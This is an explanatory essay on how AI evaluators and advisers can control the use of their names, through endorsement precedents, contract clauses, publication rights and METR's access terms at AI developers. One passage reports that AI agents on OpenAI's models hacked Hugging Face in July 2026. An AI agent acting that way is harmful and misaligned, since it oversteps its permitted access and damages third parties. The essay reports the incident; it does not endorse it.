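Which?, the British consumer organisation, has a similar scheme for its Best Buy logo. It buys and tests products, then charges the makers of the best ones to use the logo, according to its *Our statement of editorial independence*. Service companies cannot nominate themselves for its separate Recommended Provider logo, because Which? chooses which ones to assess. On a page that sells licences, Which? reports that companies renew 68.7% of its licences and that 76% of people find the logo reassuring. These figures measure the logo's commercial value rather than the accuracy of the ratings.

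CHOICE in Australia and Consumer NZ in New Zealand also license their recommendations. Consumer NZ says companies were already citing its research, sometimes wrongly, without permission or after it had gone out of date. It found that selling licences gave it more control.

The American Dental Association (ADA), which represents US dentists, awards its seal to products that meet a published standard instead of choosing the best ones. It has awarded the seal since 1931, and more than 400 products have earned it, according to the ADA's *ADA Seal of Acceptance*. Any company that sells a suitable product can apply, but it must supply data from laboratory or clinical studies, which the ADA's scientific council checks against the requirements for that type of product. The seal lasts five years, during which the company must report any changes. It appears beside an approved statement of the benefits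 the council accepted, so a toothpaste that earned it for preventing cavities could not use it to advertise whitening.

In 2016 the American Dental Association (ADA) charged $14,500 to evaluate a product and $3,500 a year if it passed, according to *What does it take to earn the American Dental Association Seal* (Nguyen, 2022). An ADA application form lists a fee of $20,000 for a product or a family of up to ten variants. The company pays this fee before the review, so the ADA keeps the money whether or not the product passes.

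The cost of the seal may put off smaller companies, and a professor of dentistry told Nguyen that products without it may be just as good. Shoppers cannot tell whether a toothpaste without the seal failed the review or was never submitted.

### Selling the name to one company

In 1994 the Arthritis Foundation, a US charity, lent its name to a range of painkillers from McNeil, the Johnson & Johnson division that makes Tylenol. McNeil guaranteed the foundation about $1 million a year from sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Odd Alliance Introduces Arthritis Pain Reliever*. The deal was set to add about 8% to the $13 million a year the foundation spent on research.

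Arthritis Foundation Pain Reliever products contained ordinary painkillers such as aspirin and ibuprofen, but in a television commercial the actress Julie Andrews said that the foundation had "helped to create" them. A retired university employee in Vermont complained, and 19 states took up the case. Vermont's attorney general argued that the advertising falsely implied that the foundation had helped to formulate the drugs and that they worked better than similar ones.

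*Tylenol Maker Settles Deceptive Ad Case* (Gram) reports that McNeil settled for nearly $2 million. It agreed to pay $250,000 for arthritis research and $90,000 to each state, and to refund customers who asked. McNeil and the foundation denied wrongdoing, and McNeil said it had already dropped the range because of poor sales. The case is relevant to any AI adviser whose name appears in a phrase like "developed with", because the foundation had a real relationship with the product but not the one the advertisement described.

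The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, made a more expensive deal in August 1997. It gave Sunbeam the exclusive right for five years to put the AMA's name and logo on products such as thermometers and blood pressure monitors, and gave the AMA a share of sales. Newton's *Doctors Vote To Ban Ama Endorsements* reports that the AMA had no plans to test the products.

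Doctors and consumer groups protested, and within about a week the AMA backed out. The Los Angeles Times' *AMA Pulling the Plug on Deal With Sunbeam* reported that its leaders admitted approving the deal "was an error". They offered instead to put health leaflets in the packaging of Sunbeam and other companies, taking only enough money to cover the cost. Sunbeam insisted on the original contract. It sued on the day it received written confirmation that the AMA would not honour the deal, according to CNN's *Sunbeam sues AMA* (1997).

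The AMA settled with Sunbeam in 1998 for $9.9 million, with $2 million for Sunbeam's expenses and $7.9 million in damages, according to California Healthline's *AMA*. The settlement was nearly six times the AMA's operating loss for 1997. The AMA also fired three executives, and its executive vice-president resigned. The deal had barely begun when the AMA paid to leave it, and nobody had shown that Sunbeam's products were faulty.

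Afterwards, the AMA's members voted to ban endorsements of products the AMA does not make. It continued to work with companies, but on different terms. For example, it had produced websites about HIV and asthma with drug companies while keeping editorial control, according to PR News' *AMA Learns Tough Lesson, Treads Carefully Into Corporate Relationships*. Under the AMA's current rules, set out in its *Update on Corporate Relationships* (2024), managers review most proposals to use its name or logo and check, among other things, whether the deal is exclusive. A board committee must also approve any deal that could carry large cancellation penalties.

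The two scandals led the attorneys general of 16 states and the District of Columbia to draft guidance for charities and companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Summary of Report by Attorneys General on Charity-Business Marketing Deals* (1999) reproduces their main points. They believed that a charity's name on a product often misleads people into thinking that the charity has endorsed the product and considers it better than competing ones. They wanted advertisers to state clearly when they had paid for the name and when the charity had not endorsed the product. They also advised charities and companies to avoid exclusive deals and to disclose any they made.

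### A sponsor's logo that shoppers took for approval

The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, which represents more than 75,000 US dietitians and other food professionals, got into trouble even though it tried to avoid endorsing anything. In March 2015 its charitable foundation announced that packs of Kraft Singles, a processed cheese, would carry the logo of its children's nutrition campaign, Kids Eat Right. The packs would call the brand a "proud supporter" of the campaign, according to the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics Foundation (2015). In return, Kraft would pay for scholarships, research and public awareness campaigns, according to Culture, a cheese magazine summarising reporting by *The New York Times*. Neither side disclosed the amount.

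The wording was accurate, since Kraft was supporting the campaign, not the reverse. The academy said that all its contracts expressly ruled out endorsements. But shoppers could not see the contract and saw only a health logo on a food for children. One dietitian said people were already asking colleagues, "Are nutritionists asking us to eat more Kraft Singles?"

More than 10,000 people signed a petition by dietitians against putting the Kids Eat Right logo on Kraft Singles, and the two sides ended the planned three-year deal that month. Kraft had already printed some of the packs, which were due in shops the same week and would probably stay there until at least July (Choi, 2015, *Program to put Kids Eat Right logo on Kraft Singles ending*). The logo therefore reached shoppers only after both organisations had decided to remove it.

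### What separated the schemes that lasted

| Scheme | Who did the testing | Who paid | Open to competitors | Control of the claim | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports' original ban | Consumer Reports | Readers | No company could use the name | Weak, because Regina chose its own quotations | Nothing to end |
| CR Recommended | Consumer Reports | The manufacturer, after the rating | Yes | Weaknesses appear with strengths | Short licences in the trial; revocable |
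| Which? Best Buy | Which? | The manufacturer, after the rating | Yes | Which? licenses the logo | Licences come up for renewal |
| ADA seal | Outside studies supplied by the company | The manufacturer, before the review | Yes | The ADA approves a statement of benefits | Expires after five years |
| Arthritis Foundation and McNeil | No testing by the foundation reported | McNeil, from sales | One company's products | The advertisement overstated the foundation's role | McNeil dropped the range; nearly $2 million settlement |
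| AMA and Sunbeam | Nobody on the AMA's behalf | Sunbeam was to pay a share of sales | No | AMA name and logo on the products | $9.9 million to leave |
| Kids Eat Right and Kraft | The logo did not depend on a test | Kraft, amount undisclosed | Terms not public | "Proud supporter" label | Ended in weeks, but packs stayed on sale |

The basis for payment explains more about which schemes lasted than whether there was a payment, because every scheme except the original ban involved a payment or the promise of one. The AMA and the Arthritis Foundation agreed to be paid from sales, which gave them a reason to want the product to do well. Consumer Reports charged a fixed price per model in its trial, so it earned nothing extra if a recommended washing machine sold more units.

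The successful bodies could also explain why they had chosen a product, because each had criteria that a product could fail. Not all of them tested products themselves, and the ADA uses data that companies provide. LG's competitors can earn the same logo as LG by making a better appliance. The AMA could not give a similar reason for choosing Sunbeam's thermometers over others, because its exclusive deal had ruled out other brands before any comparison.

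Shoppers also need to see what the body has judged. The ADA's approved statement and Consumer Reports' list of weaknesses appear with the logo or one click away. The academy's ban on endorsements was in a contract, so it could protect the academy in a dispute with Kraft but could not correct a shopper's mistake.

The damage from a bad choice depended on how hard it was to leave the agreement. Consumer Reports could have waited for its six-month licence to expire, but the AMA had committed itself for five years.

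This comparison covers only a few cases, and the failures are well known because they were embarrassing, so quieter deals with the same faults may have lasted. Protests by members ended two of the three failed deals, and an evaluator with no members might face no protest. A scheme's survival doesn't prove that its judgements were sound either. TRUSTe's privacy seal stayed in use for years despite poor checking. None of these bodies has published a test of whether licensing changed its ratings. The comparison is therefore more useful for identifying terms that an AI evaluator should refuse than for proving that any scheme protects judgement.

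### Factual mention in agreed wording

An AI evaluator could combine parts of these policies by allowing a factual mention in words it has approved. It would grant no logo, take no fee for the use of its name, and give every developer the same terms. Larkfield might allow this:

"In March 2026, Larkfield spent ten days testing whether Orrery 2 could help a beginner break into a company's network. Larkfield does not endorse products. Its full report is on its website."

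Some developers cite outside testing without identifying the testers, and this option partly solves that problem. Readers would know who did the work, what it covered and where to find the results, and they could ask Larkfield whether it had been free to publish everything. The developer would still get credit for inviting scrutiny, which is reasonable if the scrutiny was real.

Offering developers an accurate sentence about Larkfield's work also takes account of the Regina case. A court might let a developer mention the work anyway, so Larkfield is better off supplying the wording than banning all mentions and finding a worse sentence in an advertisement. Consumer Reports' neutral wording for links follows the same logic. The sentence would also put less pressure on Larkfield's judgement than a quotation would.

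The main objection to an agreed mention is that readers may still take it for approval. Many viewers misunderstood Regina's commercials even with a disclaimer on the screen, and people took Kraft's "proud supporter" label for approval even though it was true. An agreed mention would remove one of the mistakes in the Regina survey, because readers who thought Larkfield had authorised the use of its name would be right. But they could still assume that Larkfield was satisfied with the model.

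Developers can also mislead readers by choosing which evaluators to mention. If five evaluators test Orrery 2 and two publish alarming reports, the developer can name only the other three, and every sentence will be accurate. Even a complete list can mislead, because eight narrow tests on one page look like general approval, though perhaps none examined how the model responds to a suicidal teenager. An evaluator cannot prevent either problem just by wording its own mention carefully.

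Larkfield can reduce both problems by making its permission depend on full disclosure. The developer could use the sentence in marketing only if the model's system card named every outside evaluator and linked to each published report. Larkfield could also borrow from Consumer Reports and require the marketing to include Larkfield's most serious finding, for example that Orrery 2 complied with a third of disguised requests for malicious code. Few developers would put that in an advertisement, and the rest would have to leave Larkfield out, which would protect its name without a ban. In a share prospectus, though, adding the finding would probably require Larkfield's formal consent as an expert, so Larkfield should allow only the shorter sentence there or refuse.

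Where the agreed sentence appears matters as much as its wording. A television commercial or a banner has no room for the scope and date, and a disclaimer has failed with many viewers in that setting. An evaluator should therefore allow the sentence in technical documents and on web pages that link to its report, and refuse it in advertising that has no room for all of it.

Individual advisers benefit less from this option because they usually have no test to describe. "Dr Osei attended three meetings of our safety council in 2026" is accurate, but it tells readers little about the product, and a developer would print it only to benefit from her title. She could reasonably let the developer list her with the other council members, along with her fee and the subjects she advised on, but refuse to appear on product pages.

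### Whether licence income could pay for AI testing

Some evaluators might still prefer to license a mark, since factual mentions bring in no money and testing is expensive. Consumer organisations make this case themselves. Which?, for example, describes its commercial company as a source of income for its charitable work. A body that sells a licence after a test has some advantages over an evaluator that negotiates a fee beforehand, because the company cannot use the payment to change a verdict already reached.

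That protection weakens with the next test. A body that earns money only from products it recommends earns more by recommending more of them, and its staff know this. The ADA avoids part of this problem by charging its fee before the review, although companies might stop applying if too many products failed.

Consumer organisations can tolerate this incentive because they deal with many products and companies. Consumer Reports evaluates more than 2,000 products a year. If each of the ADA's 400 products brought in the same amount, rejecting one would cost it 0.25% of that income. If Larkfield sold its mark to four AI developers at the same price, rejecting one would cost it 25%, well above auditors' usual limits for a single client. Consumer Reports has large customers too. At the trial price for a manufacturer's own websites, LG would have paid $435,000 a year for its 29 appliances, but Consumer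 Reports could replace that income more easily than Larkfield could replace one of four clients.

AI models also change too quickly for a mark designed for appliances. A vacuum cleaner on sale in December is usually the same machine that a magazine tested in July. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate AI audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Orrery would have to lose its mark after each major update until Larkfield had tested the new version. The ADA lets a company submit up to ten variants of a product together, but an AI evaluator could not safely accept a family of models this way, because a smaller or newer version may behave differently.

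The third difficulty is that evaluators have no settled standard for what counts as safe. The ADA can list what a toothpaste must achieve, but no comparable list exists for a general-purpose AI model. The AEF-1 standard covers how evaluators should work, so a logo based on it would mean an evaluator had tested the model properly, but most buyers would think the model had passed.

A licensed mark may work sooner for developers' practices than for their models. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors can examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, while model behaviour needs continuous monitoring. A mark showing that a developer met a published standard for preventing the theft of its models could plausibly stay valid for a year, as long as it named the standard and did not appear beside claims about the chatbot. The evaluator would still have only a few customers, so a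 developer that wanted to support testing would do better to pay into a common fund than to buy a licence.

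## Writing the agreement

An adviser's policy on the use of its name doesn't bind a developer that hasn't agreed to it, so the policy belongs in the contract. The best time to negotiate is before the work starts. By launch week the developer has the adviser's findings and a deadline, and an adviser who asks for new terms looks obstructive.

One invented case can show what each clause does. Dr Hallam, a child psychiatrist, agrees to advise Orrery's developer for $40,000 a year from 1 January 2026. In February she reads 120 conversations between Orrery 2 and testers posing as distressed teenagers, and judges that the model handled 98 of them well. On 2 March she approves a quotation for the launch announcement: "In the 120 conversations I reviewed, Orrery 2 usually guided distressed teenagers towards help."

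Orrery 3 replaces Orrery 2 on 2 June. Two weeks later, the sales team offers Orrery 3 to a group of 40 schools in a deal worth $600,000. One slide reads "Orrery guides distressed teenagers towards help", with Dr Hallam's name and profession underneath.

### Payment and who assigns the work

With a fixed fee, paid in advance each quarter, Dr Hallam earns the same whatever she finds. If she received 1% of sales to schools instead, she would earn $6,000 from the deal and have a reason to ignore the slide. The contract should also state that no part of the fee pays for the use of her name, so she can refuse to be quoted without having to return any of the money.

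The contract should also settle who chooses the work, because a product team that picks the 120 conversations can pick easy ones. The best evidence on this point comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants must have private auditors measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of 473 of these plants, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For two years the researchers changed the system for 233 randomly selected plants. They assigned the auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a separate team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

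Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

The researchers introduced these changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements. The experiment also concerned measurements that a second team can repeat. Advice about how a chatbot should talk to teenagers is harder to check, so the result applies more directly to evaluators than to advisers like Dr Hallam.

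Kalkar and colleagues propose a common fund that would work similarly, paying AI evaluators for reaching agreed milestones, whatever their findings. They cite existing arrangements in which companies pay without having full control. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British financial regulator, can appoint an outside reviewer and make the regulated firm pay. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from car makers and the US government but has independent committees evaluate its projects.

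No such fund exists for AI yet, and few organisations can do without fees as METR does. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. An ordinary contract can still copy parts of the Gujarat system. Dr Hallam could draw her 120 conversations at random from the full set of tests, and a second psychiatrist not chosen by the developer could reread 20 of them.

### The work and the model version

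Advisory contracts often describe the work as something like "advice on safety from time to time", because the developer does not yet know what it will ask. That wording would let the developer link Dr Hallam's name to any product she had discussed. A better contract keeps the general description but has both sides sign a short record after each piece of work.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an evaluator's record should separately list the evaluator's access to the model, the information it received about the model, and the time it had. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

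The record should also list what the adviser did not examine. Dr Hallam's might read: "9–20 February 2026. Read 120 text conversations with Orrery 2, drawn at random from 900. Did not review voice conversations or any conversation longer than 30 messages." The record should include any requests the developer refused.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how to handle successive drafts. METR received one draft of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026 and another on 3 March. It published a separate review of each and recommended that readers use the first review, because it covered the report as Anthropic had originally written it. METR also promised a further review if the public text changed in a way that affected its opinions. Without dated reviews, a developer could revise a weak document after criticism and then cite the reviewer's later, more favorable review as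 if it applied to the original.

### Exact wording and approval of each use

Developers' lawyers tend to prefer a general permission to use an adviser's name and statements "for promotional purposes", so that they don't have to ask again. This also lets the sales team decide how to present the adviser's views. The adviser can instead approve each use separately, and how well that works depends on three details.

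- Silence should count as refusal. Many contracts treat a request as approved if nobody answers within a few days, which would let a developer obtain consent while Dr Hallam was on holiday.
- She should approve the finished page, including the headline, pictures and neighbouring claims, since these can turn a careful sentence into a recommendation.
- The developer should not shorten, translate or paraphrase the text without asking again. On the slide, "in the 120 conversations I reviewed" and "usually" have disappeared, along with any hint of the 22 conversations that went badly.

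Testing laboratories have a similar safeguard. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for their competence, suggests that a laboratory state in its report that nobody may reproduce only part of the report without the laboratory's approval. The standard says this helps prevent people from taking parts out of context.

The clause should also cover words that describe the relationship, such as "audited", "certified", "partner" and "independent". METR's internal rules offer a sensible test for quotations. Staff may make specific points about developers if public information supports them, but METR asks them to avoid blanket statements. "Orrery guides distressed teenagers towards help" would fail this test because it is a blanket statement.

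Developers can reasonably object that separate approval is slow on launch day. For technical documents, a factual mention agreed in advance, like Larkfield's, avoids the delay.

### Advertising, sales and investor documents

Consent to one kind of document should not extend to another. Dr Hallam might allow her name in the system card by default and in a launch announcement after approving the page. Advertisements, sales material and investor documents would each need a new signature. She would then have to consider the audience each time, and the developer could not use an old email saying "looks fine" as permission for a television commercial.

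The contract needs extra safeguards for sales material because outsiders rarely see it. It should require the developer to keep a list of every use of the adviser's name and send it to her each quarter. It should also make the developer responsible for how resellers use her name, since they have not signed anything with her. Anthropic, for instance, sells Claude partly through Accenture, whose staff talk to customers.

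Contracts sometimes oblige advisers to "cooperate reasonably" with fundraising. Dr Hallam's contract should exclude any promise to consent to a share prospectus, because her formal consent as an expert could make her liable to investors.

Certification bodies set similar limits on where their logos may appear. ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs bodies that certify management systems, meaning the way an organisation runs some part of its work. Under it, a certified company may not put the mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms to a standard. The rule matters for AI because developers can now be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 for how they manage AI. A developer that printed the mark beside its chatbot would be presenting a judgement about its procedures as a judgement about the chatbot.

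### Expiry at the next model release

A permission can end on a fixed date, at the next release, or at whichever comes first. A fixed date is easy to administer, but a one-year term is too long for AI. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations, including four reports on successive OpenAI releases between 27 February and 19 November 2025. A quotation about the first would have been three releases out of date in under nine months.

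The contract also has to define what counts as a release. Developers can change a model's behaviour without changing its name, by retraining it or altering its safety filters. A workable definition would cover any new model name or version number, and any change to the safeguards that the adviser reviewed. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, requires companies to report changes that may affect whether the product still conforms. Dr Hallam's contract needs to place the same duty on the developer, because she cannot otherwise know that it has changed a filter.

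As in the FTC's paint example, the developer can leave its dated March announcement online but should not reuse the quotation in new material. Permission should never extend automatically to Orrery 3. If the developer wants a quotation about that model, it must first let Dr Hallam review it.

### The right to publish one's own report

If the developer quotes an adviser selectively, readers can see the rest in the adviser's own report. Contracts can range from forbidding any publication to allowing it without any checks. Most of the argument in 2026 was about terms in between, which allow the evaluator to publish but let the developer approve the text or remove confidential facts.

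METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was an experiment with terms that limited developers' control over what METR published. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

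METR also described weaknesses in these terms. A company could leave silently at any time before it approved its first disclosure, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Future agreements could set a date after which the evaluator may name any company that leaves. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging them, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

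A broad right to redact can let a developer withhold much of the evidence behind an assessment, as happened when METR assessed Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR was free to publish its main conclusion, including a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The redactions included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

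Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was assessing. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A contract could address both concerns by letting a third party read everything. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to an oversight body and publishing a structured summary of the result and its limits.

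The terms for evaluators working inside the companies were in dispute for longer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that these evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

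Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want the right to approve whole reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

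On 15 October Anthropic announced a system with three levels, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes.

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it can publish | Who is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic chooses to show for a specific review | Only what Anthropic agrees to | SecureBio |
| 2 | More | Its own findings, minus redactions in agreed categories | No evaluator named |
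| 3 | Nearly what an employee sees | The same as level 2 | METR |

At level 3, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that redactions are excessive, though it cannot reveal the redacted content. These terms are much better than those of the November assessment, which began earlier and separately. Level 1 terms are much weaker and are hard to reconcile with SecureBio's promise to control its public reports. SecureBio could refuse to publish a report that Anthropic had censored, but then readers would have nothing to read. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio broader rights after its current review.

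OpenAI's terms also vary. Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The agreement therefore needs to cover access as well as publication.

Dr Hallam needs a much simpler clause: "The adviser may publish her own account of any work recorded under this agreement. She will send it to the developer 14 days before publication. The developer may correct errors and ask her to remove facts listed as confidential. She may say that it did so." If the developer does not respond within 14 days, she can publish.

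### Limits on confidentiality

A broad confidentiality clause can cancel the right to publish. Reuters saw one contract that could stop an evaluator from including confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. If "confidential" means everything the developer has not made public, it includes the test results.

Developers have secrets worth protecting, and evaluators can be a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems in 2026, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. Evaluators may also work for several competitors. Accenture, for instance, is working with Anthropic and will do similar work for other AI developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

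The companies have discussed having their own employees observe the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Observation could discourage staff from speaking frankly, and the ban could make an evaluator more dependent on one developer. Separating the evaluator's teams reduces independence less. At Anthropic, for example, the METR staff inside the company don't share their work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

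A better clause lists the confidential categories in advance. Anthropic's limits on METR include customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The developer should also give a reason for each redaction, so that readers can tell whether it protects a trade secret or hides a criticism. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives the reason for each of five redactions and comments on whether it fits.

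The contract should list what the adviser may always disclose, including the dates of the work, the model version, the fee, and that she did not approve a particular use of her name. Its confidentiality terms should not cover reports to regulators and courts. In the US, SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

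### Withdrawal of consent

Even a careful quotation can become wrong before the next release. If Dr Hallam learns in April that Orrery 2 gave dangerous advice in long conversations, she needs a way to retract what she said in March. If the agreement has no withdrawal clause, the developer can argue that she gave permission to quote her for the full term.

Developers prefer to let an adviser withdraw her endorsement only for listed reasons, such as a new safety finding or a breach of contract. This protects their investment in a campaign, but it makes her prove her reason to the company she is criticising. She should be able to withdraw at any time without having to give a reason, refund fees or pay for reprinting. The risk of sudden withdrawal also gives the developer a reason not to build a campaign around one person.

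A deadline makes the right practical, and five working days is enough to change a website or a slide. Printed material takes longer to replace, as when Kraft packs stayed in shops after the deal ended, so she might refuse permission for anything the developer cannot recall. The developer should also directly tell everyone who received the old claim, because the 40 schools may still remember a slide after the developer deletes it.

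ISO/IEC 17065 gives certification bodies comparable powers. When a body suspends or withdraws a certificate, the company must stop using any advertising that refers to it. The body must also act against misleading uses of its mark, for example by demanding a correction, withdrawing the certificate or publicising the offence. An adviser who licenses a logo could copy these terms almost word for word.

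### No penalty for criticism

A developer can make all the other rights useless by punishing an adviser who uses them, most simply through a clause forbidding negative statements. OpenAI put such clauses in its exit agreements, with departing employees' vested shares at stake. Reporting by Vox in May 2024 led the company to release former employees from the clauses. The next month, current and former staff of AI companies published a letter about their freedom to raise concerns, which Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers also signed, according to Computer Weekly. Outside advisers need the same freedom, and they should delete any clause that prohibits "disparagement" or harm to the developer's reputation.

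The contract should also say that the developer may not end the agreement, cut the fee or reduce access because of anything the adviser has truthfully said. Motives are hard to prove, so adding a fixed term works better than relying on this ban alone. If the developer can end Dr Hallam's contract early only for a serious breach, or by paying her until 31 December, it gains little by inventing an excuse to dismiss her.

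A trust can give stronger protection. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep users' posts. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million over six years. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the trust's legal entity holds the members' contracts, and nobody can end one without the trustees' consent. The board still relies on Meta to refill the trust, and few developers would set up a trust for a handful of advisers.

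Evaluators know that no contract can make a developer renew. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They told readers that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report. Reuters did not suggest that OpenAI threatened anyone. A contract could reduce this pressure by covering two or three assessments, so that the evaluator would not lose the second because of a harsh first report.

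### Dr Hallam's slide with and without each clause

On 25 June, Dr Hallam hears about the slide from a friend who works at one of the schools. She has received $20,000, in payments on 1 January and 1 April, and the developer owes her two more payments of $10,000.

| Clause | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment and assignment | Her $40,000 does not depend on the sale | Under a 1% commission, she would lose $6,000 if the sale fell through |
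| Work and version | The record shows that she reviewed 120 conversations with Orrery 2 | The developer can say she advised on "Orrery" |
| Wording and approval | The shortened sentence is a breach | A general permission may cover paraphrases |
| Separate consent | The slide is a breach even if it quotes her exactly | Approval of the announcement may cover sales |
| Expiry | Her permission for new uses ended on 2 June | The quotation may stay in use for years |
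| Right to publish | She can publish her results, including the 22 failures | The schools see only the developer's version |
| Confidentiality limits | She can tell the schools that she never approved the slide | The developer can claim that its sales material is secret |
| Withdrawal | The slide goes within five working days, and the developer writes to all 40 schools | She must negotiate or sue |
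| No penalty for criticism | She receives the remaining $20,000 | The developer can end the contract on 1 July and keep it |

The clauses on wording, separate consent and expiry each prohibit the slide. The overlap is useful because the sales team might fix only one problem. If the team restored her full sentence, it would still lack her consent to use it in sales material. If she then consented, the quotation would still be about a model the schools were not buying.

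A financial penalty is a weak deterrent here, since the deal is worth 15 times her annual fee. The contract could set a sum for each unapproved use, but courts in many countries will not enforce a sum meant mainly to punish. The money should go to a charity, because otherwise she would profit from misuse of her name. The duty to correct the claim with every school is likely to deter the sales team more, because it puts the $600,000 at risk.

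## Responding when a name is misused or the adviser disagrees

Dr Hallam's contract lets her demand that the developer remove the slide, but she still has to decide what to do on the day she hears about it. Her response depends on whether the developer has misused her name or only disagreed with her. The slide misuses her name by linking her to a claim about a model she never reviewed. If the developer had described her work accurately and then rejected her advice, that would be a disagreement. Developers are entitled to reject advice, so a disagreement affects her name only if the developer keeps citing her to reassure people about something she opposed.

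### Six responses and their costs

| Response | What it can achieve | What it costs the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Private correction | The developer removes or fixes the claim, but people who saw it may never know | An hour's work and a little goodwill |
| Public clarification of what the work covered | Readers get an accurate account, and nobody has to be accused of anything | Some goodwill, and any prestige that the mistaken version brought |
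| Public dissent from a decision | Outsiders learn that the company's experts do not all support it | Perhaps the next contract, and a lawsuit if she reveals secrets |
| Withdrawal of consent | The developer loses the right to use her name in new material | A cooler relationship, while old copies stay in circulation |
| Resignation | The company can no longer claim her current support | Her access, her influence and any remaining fee |
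| Legal action | A court may order a correction or compensation | Legal fees, and often years of delay |

Many misuses are careless, so a private request is usually the best first step. Dr Hallam should write to whoever signed her contract, attach the slide, name the clauses it breaks, supply accurate wording and set a deadline. She should also ask who received the slide.

The deadline in the adviser's letter matters more than its tone. Suppose the schools plan to sign on Wednesday 1 July. The contract gives the developer five working days to act, so if Dr Hallam writes on Thursday 25 June, the developer can wait until 2 July, a day after the sale. She should ask for a correction by Monday and warn the developer that she will otherwise write to the schools herself on Tuesday. Her letter to the schools could be three sentences: "In February I read 120 conversations with Orrery 2. I have not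 reviewed Orrery 3. I did not approve the slide that uses my name."

Waiting does the most harm when somebody is about to rely on the claim, as the schools are. It also does harm when other people are repeating the claim, since each copy needs its own correction, and when the adviser's silence looks like agreement. Waiting makes more sense before the developer has decided, because an adviser who publicly attacks a plan the company is still debating may lose her chance to change it.

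The later steps in the table are harder to reverse. Withdrawing a name can cost little under a contract like Dr Hallam's and a great deal under one like the American Medical Association's with Sunbeam. Lawsuits are the slowest option. Consumers Union was still in court over Regina's commercials four years after the first one aired. An adviser does not have to take the steps in order, and in an emergency she may need to skip most of them.

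### METR and the word "audited"

A public clarification can be necessary even if the developer has described the work accurately. In March 2023 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 describing tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. OpenAI called this work red teaming and disclosed its main limits. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out hidden abilities. It also never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. According to the card, a reliable judgement of the released model would require new tests without these limits.

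Some people came to think of METR as an auditor. In 2024, METR said publicly that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. Confidentiality agreements covered all of the work, METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect release decisions.

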